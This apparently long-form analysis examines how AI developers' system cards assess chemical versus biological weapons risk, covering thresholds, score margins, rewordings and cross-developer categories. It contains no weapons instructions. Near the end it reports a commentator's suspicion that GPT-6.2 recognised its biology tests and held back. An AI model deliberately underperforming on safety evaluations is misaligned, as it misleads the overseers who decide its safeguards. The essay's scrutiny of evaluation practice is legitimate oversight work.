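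For chemistry, Anthropic describes monitoring, along with filters that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate use. These measures probably keep the chemical risk down in practice, but the argument from Mythos Preview includes no assessment of them.

### The case for relying on it

The best defence of Anthropic's approach is that a weaker model adds little risk. If chemists have already found that a stronger model makes errors that would cause an attacker to fail, having them examine a weaker one will rarely change a decision. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and their time is better spent on models that might be dangerous in new ways. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's practice of skipping costly tests for models that don't advance the frontier.

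Anthropic also draws a modest conclusion, claiming only that Opus 4.8 is no worse than Mythos Preview, not that it is safe. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's thresholds, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview. Anthropic applies the corresponding protections to Opus 4.8 as well, so the protections for known chemical weapons don't depend on the inference.

The inference from one domain to the other matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic concluded that neither model crosses the threshold. For Mythos Preview, it cited limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. Those weaknesses would hamper work in chemistry as much as in biology, so the inference looks fairly safe here.

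On the whole, the defence works for the decision to release Opus 4.8, since the test results would make a clear chemical advantage over Mythos Preview surprising. It works less well as a description of chemical risk. The evidence it gives readers about Opus 4.8 and chemical weapons consists of chemists' opinions of a different model and a tie on a general chemistry test. A developer can reasonably decide that this is enough, provided it says so, as Anthropic did.

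The defence also works only if the new model is no stronger on the evidence the developer cites. That condition became harder to meet within two months.

### Opus 5 and the missing argument

Anthropic also skipped dedicated chemical red-teaming for Opus 5. The July card makes a general claim that Opus 5 poses no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, instead of arguing from what chemists found in an earlier model. Mythos 5 had succeeded Mythos Preview as Anthropic's strongest model.

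Anthropic's May argument would have been hard to defend if repeated with Mythos 5 as the reference model. Opus 5 scored 61.6% on the harder organic chemistry test and Mythos 5 scored 58.9%, so the chemistry premise would be false. The biology premise would be doubtful, since Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests.

The 2.7-point chemistry lead might be noise. Anthropic ran the test on Opus 5 with 1,260 attempts and excluded 10 of them because they timed out. If every attempt were an independent pass or fail, and Mythos 5 had about as many, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 2 percentage points. The lead is not much larger than that, and repeated attempts at the same problems would make the true uncertainty larger. But arguing for an upper limit requires evidence that the new model is no better, and the best estimate is that it is better.

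Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above Opus 5 for reasons beyond the failed protein-design runs. It reports that Opus 5 gets stuck in exhaustive checks of its own work and puts too much effort into marginal improvements. Both habits would probably slow a chemistry project too.

These habits might not matter equally in every domain. The chemists complained that Mythos Preview was sloppy, and a model that checks everything might avoid some of the mistakes they saw. It is unknown whether Opus 5 would do so, because Anthropic observed these habits in protein design and software.

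The conclusion about novel weapons has the same gap. Anthropic ends its reasoning by saying that the observed behaviours limit the model's usefulness for "the development of novel biological weapons", but the threshold it then declares uncrossed also covers chemical weapons.

Under the either-domain rule, a biological finding alone can show that a model crosses a threshold, but showing that it stays below one takes evidence from both domains. The missing chemical evidence therefore makes little difference for CB-1, which Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed. The chemical half of the claim that Opus 5 stays below CB-2 rests on an inference that the card doesn't set out.

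A small change of wording between the May and July cards makes it harder to tell which domain a rating rests on. Both cards have a table of the same five automated tests, sorted into known and novel biological weapons. Anthropic defines CB-1 as "non-novel biological weapons" and CB-2 as "novel biological weapons" in the May caption. It expands both to "chemical and biological weapons" in the July caption, but still describes the tests as evaluations for biological risks.

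The July caption describes the thresholds more accurately, and the change may have been only a correction. But all five tests concern viruses, DNA or RNA, and a hurried reader of the July caption could think they also covered chemical weapons.

### Direct chemical evidence in the Mythos cards

The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a direct chemical finding, since Anthropic's red-teaming panel included specialists in chemical defence. Two of their ratings were favourable and one was a 0.

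Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, which matches level 3 of the scoring rubric, "comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist", whereas the biologists' median was 2. If that reading is right, these two chemists rated the model's help above the typical rating in biology. The model may be at least as helpful in chemistry, the domain that Anthropic tests least, as it is in biology.

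Three reviewers who disagree this much can't establish that. Their disagreement also matters for the earlier argument about Opus 4.8, because if chemists can differ by three points on a five-point scale when rating one model, a limit based on their view of Mythos Preview depends a good deal on which chemists Anthropic asked.

Other evidence in the September card is hard to assign to a domain:

- Anthropic's own STEM fellows tried to design a "novel or enhanced agent" with the model. The company doesn't specify whether the agents were chemical or biological.
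- It pools the red-teamers' complaints, which include scaling errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. Chemists or biologists could have made any of them.
- It lists the exercise on an engineered crop disease under "known and novel CB weapons", although the task was purely biological.

The automated tests are easier to assign to a domain because Anthropic labels them as tests for known or novel biological weapons, without mentioning chemistry. This label is clearer than the July caption, and it leaves expert red-teaming as the only chemical evidence behind the CB-2 determination. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, raises the dependence on human-run evaluations as an issue for the determination as a whole.

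In September, Anthropic also made the scope of CB-2 more explicit by changing July's "agent design and deployment" to "chemical or biological agent design and deployment". The "or" supports reading CB-2 as a threshold that either domain can meet.

The extra protections are narrower than the threshold. Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5, which restrict access to dual-use research biology, because of the model's advanced capabilities in this area. If the two higher chemistry ratings are accurate, it would be useful to know why the additional restrictions cover only biology. One possible reason is that contagious agents spread, so the same degree of help may justify stricter limits in biology. Readers cannot tell from a joint rating whether this was Anthropic's reasoning.

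Two of the chemists rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 as equivalent to that from its predecessor, Mythos 5, which suggests that chemists had examined Mythos 5 too. If so, the comparison Anthropic made for Opus 5 would have some direct chemical evidence behind it.

How reassuring the comparison is depends on what those chemists found. In its summary of the Mythos 5 results, Anthropic says that ruling out CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether this applies to chemical weapons, biological weapons or both. A statement that Opus 5 is no worse than Mythos 5 is therefore less reassuring than the same comparison with Mythos Preview would have been.

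Comparisons of this kind affect a large share of Anthropic's releases. Between May and July 2026, the company described Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as not advancing its frontier. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it gave the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5 and treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. A reader who looks to Opus 5 for chemical evidence has to go back to Mythos 5, and then to whatever the chemists reported.

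Chains of comparison can also hide gradual progress. Each new model may be better at chemistry than the one before by a margin small enough to pass as a tie. After several releases, the newest model could be well ahead of the last one that chemists examined, even though each comparison looked reasonable. Occasional chemical red-teaming of a model outside the frontier would reveal this and test whether the inference had been sound.

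## Results close to a threshold

Small gains from one release to the next matter most when a model is near a threshold, because the next gain could carry it across. A model can be near in different ways. Its score on a test may fall just above or below a cutoff the developer set for that test. The developer may weigh all the evidence and still be unable to rule out that the model crosses a threshold. Or the model may reach an early-warning line, which the developer sets below the threshold. Readers who learn only whether a model crossed the threshold can't tell whether it was near in any of these ways.

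### Scores near the 0.80 line

On its two long virology tasks, Anthropic counts an overall score as notable only if it is greater than 0.80. Its cards from May to September 2026 give these scores:

| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Opus 5 | 0.802 | 0.872 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Every model exceeds the threshold on the second task. On the first, the scores fall on both sides of the threshold, within 0.04 of each other, and don't follow the models' general ability. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on the first task, although Anthropic found significant gains across its chemical and biological tests as a whole. Mythos 5's answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earn marks. Anthropic doesn't regard the lower score as a real loss of ability.

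Opus 5 scored 0.802, the result closest to the threshold, which requires a score greater than 0.80. Anthropic describes this score as meeting the benchmark. Rounded to two decimals, as the company does for the other models, the score would be 0.80 and would not exceed the threshold.

The text of the July card doesn't give the number of runs behind this score or how much they varied, so an illustration needs assumed figures. Suppose Opus 5 did the task ten times, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. The standard error of its average is then:

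0.05 / √10 ≈ 0.016

The 95% confidence interval around 0.802 is about 0.77 to 0.84. The score is above the 0.80 threshold by only an eighth of a standard error. With this much variation, it would take roughly 2,400 runs to tell a true average of 0.802 from one of 0.80.

On the same assumptions, Opus 4.8's score of 0.77 is also statistically indistinguishable from the 0.80 threshold, but only narrowly, since its interval is 0.73 to 0.81. The difference between the two models' scores could easily be chance. A reader told only that Opus 4.8 missed the threshold and Opus 5 reached it would probably infer progress, although Opus 5 did slightly worse on the second task.

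The figure for Opus 5 is also the highest score from any snapshot of the model. Using the highest score makes sense when estimating the most a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If Anthropic had tested three equally good snapshots, each with the standard error above, the best score would on average exceed their true level by about 0.013, so a result of 0.802 would suggest a true level of about 0.79.

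More runs wouldn't remove errors that come from the test itself. When Anthropic updated the software for its multiple-choice virology test in September, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and both models are far above that test's threshold of 0.221. But on the first long task, a shift of 0.04 toward the threshold would move any model in the table across it.

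In the May card, Anthropic scores the design of the genetic sequence and the design of the laboratory protocol separately, and the overall scores match the product of the two. On the first task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.87 on the two parts, for an overall score of 0.77. Mythos Preview scored 0.90 on both, for an overall score of 0.81. If Anthropic does multiply the scores, gains of 0.02 and 0.03 on the parts are enough to move a model across the threshold.

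### Why 0.80 is not the threshold

The CB-1 threshold concerns what people with basic technical training could do with a model's help, but no such people take part in the virology tasks, which measure how well a model's plan matches a grading rubric. A model could score 0.85 and still be hard for a beginner to use. It could also score 0.75 because it left out steps that a beginner would have asked about next.

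Anthropic doesn't use the line as a threshold. In June, it called the automated results one indicator among several and wrote that it would have classed Mythos 5 as CB-1 without compelling evidence to the contrary. A score of 0.77 wasn't compelling enough, so the classification would have been the same whether the score was above or below the line.

No other score serves as the threshold either. Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. This is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but it leaves outsiders with no agreed scale for measuring how far a model is from CB-1 or CB-2.

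Some thresholds are easier to interpret. For the RNA design test, Anthropic compares models with 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. It sets one threshold at the 75th percentile of these people and another at the best human result. Mythos 5's average design score passed the lower threshold, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic plots the individual results, so readers can see how close the model was to the upper threshold and how much its results varied. But Anthropic calls the test a necessary but insufficient indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, and the test isn't relevant to most of the work in chemistry.

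### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the doubt was more about the company's overall judgement than about any single score. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary ASL-2 protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. To release a model that had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the stricter ASL-3 protections in place and assess the model again to confirm that it didn't need even stricter ones.

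A model just below a threshold doesn't fit well into either route, because it hasn't crossed the threshold but isn't far from it. For Opus 4, Anthropic resolved this by applying ASL-3 as a precaution. In effect, the company had to show that the model was safely below the threshold, and when it couldn't, it treated the model as though it had crossed.

The ASL-3 protections include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limits on who can get an exemption, and measures against theft of the model. Biology probably prompted the decision to apply them to Opus 4, but because the protections covered CBRN weapons as a group, Anthropic didn't have to say how close the model was to the threshold in each domain. A reader could have concluded that Opus 4 was close to giving dangerous help with nuclear weapons, although no published evidence supported this.

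### Claude Mythos 5 and CB-2

The result closest to the novel-weapons threshold so far appeared in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but placed it "near the border" and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

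One of the three pieces of evidence that pointed most strongly towards crossing the threshold was an earlier version of the crop-disease exercise, with six teams. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The exercise is weak evidence that generalists do better than specialists. If general and specialist teams were equally good and chance decided the ranking, the top two of six teams would both be generalists one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that the model closes the gap between the groups. As in the later exercise, every team had the model.

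The next piece of evidence came from a test in which models predicted which altered viral shells would assemble. Earlier models did worse when Anthropic gave them potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5's performance did not change. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Finally, expert red-teamers in biology and chemistry called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

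Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and its designs were often too complicated. It also carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and it missed how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also argued that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best from a model still takes a lot of expertise. These are sensible reasons for caution about the scores, but the last is weaker for CB-2 than for CB-1, because the CB-2 threshold involves a well-resourced team that could hire people with that expertise.

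The chemical results deserve more attention than they received in the conclusion. Chemical red-teamers rated the model's help at or near specialist level, occasionally approaching that of a world-leading expert. This was higher than the median rating in biology. In a separate trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model gained significantly, but the comparison group was very small.

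Chemists also reported weaknesses, including arithmetic errors, trouble writing correct molecular notation and difficulty going beyond the published literature on threats. The model couldn't solve the problems of scaling up an attack. These limits may well keep it below CB-2 in chemistry. But two of the three pieces of evidence Anthropic cites to show that the model is close to the threshold are purely biological, and "near the border" applies to chemical and biological weapons together. The card doesn't say whether chemistry alone would be near the border.

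Anthropic's new restrictions covered only biology. The company limited frontier biology research in Fable 5, the general-access version, and sent users who triggered the filter to an Opus model.

Anthropic also handled doubt differently in the two decisions. It acted as though Opus 4 had crossed the threshold because it couldn't rule out the capability, but it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed, although it was unsure. The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to respond to a CB-2 model by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, which it had already started doing for biology. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

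Theft is harder to address. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this. Its policy makes only an industry-wide recommendation for securing models that cross the CB-2 threshold, and meeting it would probably require much stronger security than Anthropic has. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, this gap would have been more obvious.

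Anthropic's wording was firmer by September. The summary of its Mythos 5.1 card says the company has "determined" that the model doesn't cross CB-2, although it reports modest gains over Mythos 5. The firmer wording has some support. Biology red-teamers who had tried both models rated the new one equal or lower, and specialists came out slightly ahead in the new crop-disease exercise. But the margin below the threshold can't have grown much if the model is a little more capable overall and has the same main weaknesses.

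### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against a threshold that it had changed the month before. The table compares the two wordings, which Anthropic quotes in its May card.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) | Effect on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers make and use a weapon | Replaces scarce experts, so that a team can complete the whole process | Harder to cross |
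| Example of a team | Moderate resources and expert support | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |

The change to the team could shift the result in either direction, because a richer team needs less help from a model to succeed but also has less to gain from one.

Anthropic calls the change to the threshold a clarification of what it had always meant. It believes that its past arguments that a model did not cross the old threshold would also show that the model does not cross the new one. On its policy page, however, Anthropic says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat better, and it lists this separately from the minor changes in terminology.

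The case that Anthropic loosened the threshold rests mostly on the first row. Significantly helping a team is a lower bar than replacing one of the few people who could do the job. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. That sounds very much like significant help, but it doesn't meet the threshold as newly worded because the model still can't replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

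Anthropic's defence doesn't address this objection. Past decisions remain valid if every model that stayed below the old threshold also stays below the new one. But a model could still cross the old threshold and stay below the new one, which is the possibility that matters for Mythos 5.

The June card doesn't show that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold, because version 3.1 also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the card doesn't establish that the model could help with weapons on that scale. The new wording is stricter on this point, since a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts. It also describes the missing expertise more precisely, which makes the threshold easier to discuss with biologists. On balance, the change was more than a "clarification", because it raised the threshold for the kind of help that counts and lowered it for harm, shortly before a model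 arrived for which the kind of help was the main question.

Anthropic could have avoided much of this dispute by judging Mythos 5 under both the old and new wordings of the threshold. Readers should know whether the answer depends on which wording is used.

### Warning lines below the threshold

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses critical capability levels as its thresholds, and the company tests models against lower "alert thresholds" to gain time for further tests and safeguards. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for the framework's first CBRN level. The company took precautions while it continued to assess whether the model had reached the level itself. The level's name covers all four CBRN domains, so readers can't tell from the alert alone whether biology, chemistry or both triggered it.

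Anthropic's original 2023 policy also had a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer", intended to detect danger while there was still room for training to grow about sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain, which it didn't name, had not been explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions.

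The current policy keeps this idea only for automated research, where Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding protections. It makes no such suggestion for chemical and biological weapons. An intermediate level for these weapons might cover models that substantially speed up expert teams but can't replace the leading specialists. Based on Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 would probably have reached that level, and the company could have said so without settling whether the model crossed CB-2.

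A useful warning line has to be far enough below the threshold to allow for both progress and error:

distance ≥ largest likely gain before the next test + allowance for measurement error

Suppose, for illustration, that a model might gain 0.04 on a test before the next round, and that the standard error is 0.016. To allow for that gain and two standard errors, the warning line should be about 0.07 below the threshold, so if danger began at 0.90, the warning should come at 0.83. But nobody knows which score, if any, marks the start of danger. The CB-2 decision in particular depended on qualities such as originality and strategic judgement, for which Anthropic has no agreed scale.

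Warning lines also become less useful over time. The line on the multiple-choice virology test once separated stronger models from weaker ones, but every recent model that Anthropic reports has scored at least twice that line.

Developers sometimes change the thresholds as well. For the test on evading DNA-order screening, Anthropic defined "high concern" in July as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen, and in September as meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. The July definitions were odd because a model could reach high concern with one pathogen without reaching "low concern", which required all ten. The September definitions are in a logical order, but high concern is much harder to reach. The change has had little practical effect because Anthropic plans to drop the test, doubting that a good score means the designs would work, but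 a similar change to a threshold that triggered protections would have mattered a good deal.

Companies will learn to ignore an intermediate warning line if nothing happens when a model reaches it. But if reaching it triggers strong protections, the line becomes another threshold, with its own close calls and disputes over wording. Strong protections also burden ordinary users. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5 users to the weaker Opus 4.8. The best use of the warning line is probably to trigger more testing, which is less burdensome than restricting a model and addresses the uncertainty directly.

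If all domains shared a single warning line, chemistry could also approach the threshold unnoticed once biology had triggered the warning.

### A margin for each domain

Adjectives are a poor way to report a margin, meaning how far a model is from a threshold and how sure the developer is about it. In May, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons for Opus 4.8 as "very low but not negligible", given its safeguards. In June, it rated the same risk for Mythos 5 as "low but still not negligible", while describing its analysis as very similar to that in previous cards. Readers can't tell whether the missing "very" reflects a stronger model, weaker confidence in the safeguards or just an edit.

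Where tests produce scores, the margin can be a number with an interval around it. For an expert judgement, it can be a short account of what still keeps the model below the threshold. The June card already contains most of the material for Mythos 5:

| | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the model is close | Generalists kept up with specialists; strong results on viral shells | Ratings near specialist level, sometimes higher |
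| What still holds it back | Few new ideas, overcomplicated designs, poor recovery from errors | Arithmetic errors, few ideas beyond published work, unsolved scaling problems |
| Stated distance from CB-2 | Only for both domains together | Only for both domains together |

Filling in the last row separately for each weapon domain would show readers which improvements to watch for. For example, a model that stopped making arithmetic errors might move much closer to the threshold in chemistry while staying where it was in biology.

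It would also show how much of the margin depends on the model itself. Anthropic expects that better prompting and supporting software could reduce some of the weaknesses its red-teamers found, such as invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. Any part of the margin that comes from such weaknesses could shrink after release without a change to the model. A developer that relies on these weaknesses should say so and test the model again when prompting or supporting software improves.

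For some domains, such as chemistry in the case of Opus 5, the entry would have to be "not measured".

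## Comparing developers that use different categories

Two developers could test the same model, agree on its capabilities, and still report different results because each sorts weapon risks into its own categories. Differences between developers' published results can therefore reflect their categories as much as their models.

### Labels and thresholds

OpenAI and Meta both group chemical and biological weapons in one category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High for "Biological and Chemical risk". Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a relatively small coding model that anyone can download and modify, and places it within the "moderate" risk threshold of Meta's framework.

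Other developers name all four domains. Amazon's 2025 framework has a single threshold, for a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Google DeepMind also uses the term "CBRN" for the level whose alert threshold Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also lists all four domains, but in a passage about requests the model should refuse. A developer can make a model refuse to discuss nuclear weapons without knowing how much the model could help with them. So the longer list isn't evidence that xAI tested more domains than OpenAI or Meta did.

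Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. In 2025, it tested a range of models and couldn't rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, which it judged together.

| Developer | Domains in the label | Do thresholds differ by domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Chemical, biological | No, both thresholds cover both domains |
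| OpenAI (2026) | Biological, chemical | No, one rating covers both |
| Meta (2026) | Chemical, biological | Yes, the second threshold is biological only |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | All four | No, one level covers all four |
| Amazon (2025) | All four | No, one threshold covers all four |
| xAI (2025) | All four, for refusals | The refusal rule treats all four as one group |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Biological, chemical | No, one conclusion covers both |

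Of the seven developers, only Meta has a separate threshold for a single weapon domain, though four of the rows describe documents from 2025 and developers revise these policies often.

### CB2 is not CB-2

Meta defines its two thresholds, CB1 and CB2, differently from Anthropic's two, CB-1 and CB-2, so the similar names do not indicate a shared scale.

Meta describes CB1 as the potential spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 as the potential spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Anthropic's CB-2 also involves capable attackers, but it covers chemical weapons too. So unlike an Anthropic announcement that a model is below CB-2, a Meta announcement that a model is below CB2 includes no claim about chemical weapons.

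Meta's definitions also don't cover a model that helps expert chemists develop a new chemical weapon, because CB1 concerns less skilled people and CB2 concerns biology. Meta may think such a weapon could never do enough damage to count as high-impact. That would be defensible, but the definitions alone don't show whether Meta considered the case.

The companies also measure against different baselines. Anthropic asks what an attacker could do with the model. Meta asked whether releasing its Code World Model would add to the risk from models that people could already download. Meta compared it with three of those models (Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b) and found that it performed at or below their level. A model can pass this test and still be dangerous if the others are equally dangerous.

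Most of Meta's evidence concerns biology, as the company acknowledges. Ten of the eleven tests Meta ran under the chemical and biological heading are about biology, if each part of a test suite counts separately. The other is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark that tests knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) |
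|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

In biology, the Code World Model scores clearly lower than the other three models, and its 95% confidence interval doesn't overlap with any of theirs. In chemistry, it is 1.3 points behind Qwen3-Coder, but each score has an uncertainty of more than 4 points. The chemistry scores are less precise largely because that part has only 408 questions, compared with 1,273 in biology. Meta's conclusion that the model is no riskier than its peers is therefore better supported in biology than in chemistry, although neither score is alarming.

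Meta and Anthropic both use versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems. Meta's Code World Model scored 23.8% on the text-only questions, against 22.0% for human experts. Anthropic's threshold for its multiple-choice virology test is 0.221, or about 22%, so a model that Meta rates as moderate could exceed it. The two scores can't be compared exactly, because Anthropic's version includes images and Meta's score has an interval of about six points on each side. Still, the example shows why readers can't convert one company's rating into another's, even when the tests are nearly the same.

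### OpenAI's move away from CBRN

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, tracked CBRN as one category with four levels, from Low to Critical. In 2024, the company gave its o1 models a single Medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risk, mainly because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its CBRN category with "Biological and Chemical" and kept only two levels, High and Critical. It moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of "research categories", which it planned to study further but set no thresholds for. This is more informative than dropping the two domains without comment, because it shows that OpenAI still considered them possible sources of severe harm. But OpenAI's ratings no longer cover either domain.

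The change makes the ratings harder to compare over time. OpenAI removed two domains and two levels from the scale between the "Medium" rating in 2024 and the "High" rating in 2025, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the danger rose by one step on a fixed scale. Losing the domains probably matters little here, since the rating was based on biology both before and after the change. Losing the levels matters more, because OpenAI no longer has a rating below High that distinguishes a model that has made progress towards the threshold from one that has made none.

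OpenAI first applied the new High level in July 2025. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* called the decision precautionary, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice "to create severe biological harm", which it described as its threshold for High. The framework's definition is broader and covers known biological or chemical threats. The company's short explanation does not indicate how the model performed in chemistry.

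Journalists took the announcement to be about biology. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the category's full name but mentioned only bioterrorism in the headline. This was a fair reading given OpenAI's explanation, but the same headline could easily have appeared if chemistry had caused the rating.

OpenAI has since rated one leading model after another High. It gave this rating to its main reasoning model in the *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025 and to GPT-5.6 eleven months later. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reports the same rating for the next flagship, describing its capabilities as "High, but not yet Critical". OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 High when it released the model on November 17, 2026. The models' chemistry capabilities could have improved greatly over this period without changing the rating.

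A rating can also change after release. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. Employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Users had reportedly asked about both biological weapons and poisons, and many poisons are chemical. Outsiders cannot tell from a single rating for biological and chemical risk whether the company had become less worried about one or both.

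### Chemistry in OpenAI's late-2026 cards

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a chapter called "Biological and Chemical Capabilities". Two of its headings are for tests of High and Critical "biological capabilities", and a third is for "additional informational assessments". None of these headings mentions chemistry, so a reader would have to search the sections themselves for chemical results.

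Published commentary on the chapter is also about biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes four of its exercises:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a biological hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks for new methods in computational biology. Its tasks include predicting molecular properties, which is the closest any of the four comes to chemistry.
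- An outside company, Sequitur Research, had the model run a simulated laboratory and modify the DNA of three harmless organisms.
- Two experts in pandemic science tried to draw out dangerous ideas with open-ended prompts, and found the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats.

All four are sensible ways to examine biological risk, though OpenAI calls some of them exploratory. None of them tests how much the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

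thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds the biological results hard to reconcile. OpenAI's tests for the High level went down slightly and its tests for the Critical level showed small progress, while Sequitur found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident that it doesn't. Nobody can have the equivalent argument about chemistry without chemical results to disagree over.

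OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) has a medicinal chemistry heading under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". The eight tests named in its "Biological and Chemical" risk chapter are all biological, from troubleshooting virology experiments to predicting protein function. A company that can measure how well a model helps chemists design drugs has some of the skills needed to measure chemical risk. A drug-design score could show when a model had improved enough in chemistry to justify calling in chemical weapons experts, although it wouldn't measure weapons risk itself.

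The evidence behind three joint labels then looks like this:

| Card | Biology | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Automated and human-run tests | Expert red-teaming | Outside both thresholds |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) | Eight named tests | Medicinal chemistry, tested as a benefit | Outside the category |
| Meta, Code World Model (May 2026) | Ten tests | One multiple-choice test | Outside the category |

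Biology has the most tests in every row. Anthropic's chemical evidence is the most direct of the three, though it comes from only three reviewers.

### A model that is dangerous only in chemistry

Suppose a future model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a known chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage, but was no better at biology than today's weakest models. The developers would describe this model differently.

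If a model were dangerous only in chemistry, Anthropic would announce that it had crossed CB-1, since strength in either chemistry or biology is enough. Under the definition in its April 2025 framework, OpenAI would rate the model High in "Biological and Chemical". Meta would assess it under CB1. Amazon would announce that it had reached a CBRN threshold if its help would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy the weapon. None of these announcements would show that the problem was confined to chemistry, and Amazon's might also cause needless worry about nuclear weapons.

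The differences grow if the same model could also help specialists develop new chemical weapons.

| Developer | Helps beginners with known chemical weapons | Helps specialists with new chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 crossed | CB-2 crossed, if the model replaces scarce experts and the harm could match COVID-19 |
| OpenAI (2025 definitions) | High | Unclear, because the example given for Critical is a biological agent |
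| Meta | Covered by CB1 | Not covered by CB1 or CB2 |

The same model could therefore cross Anthropic's upper threshold but have no applicable threshold at Meta. A journalist or official who compared the announcements would probably conclude that Anthropic had built the more dangerous system.

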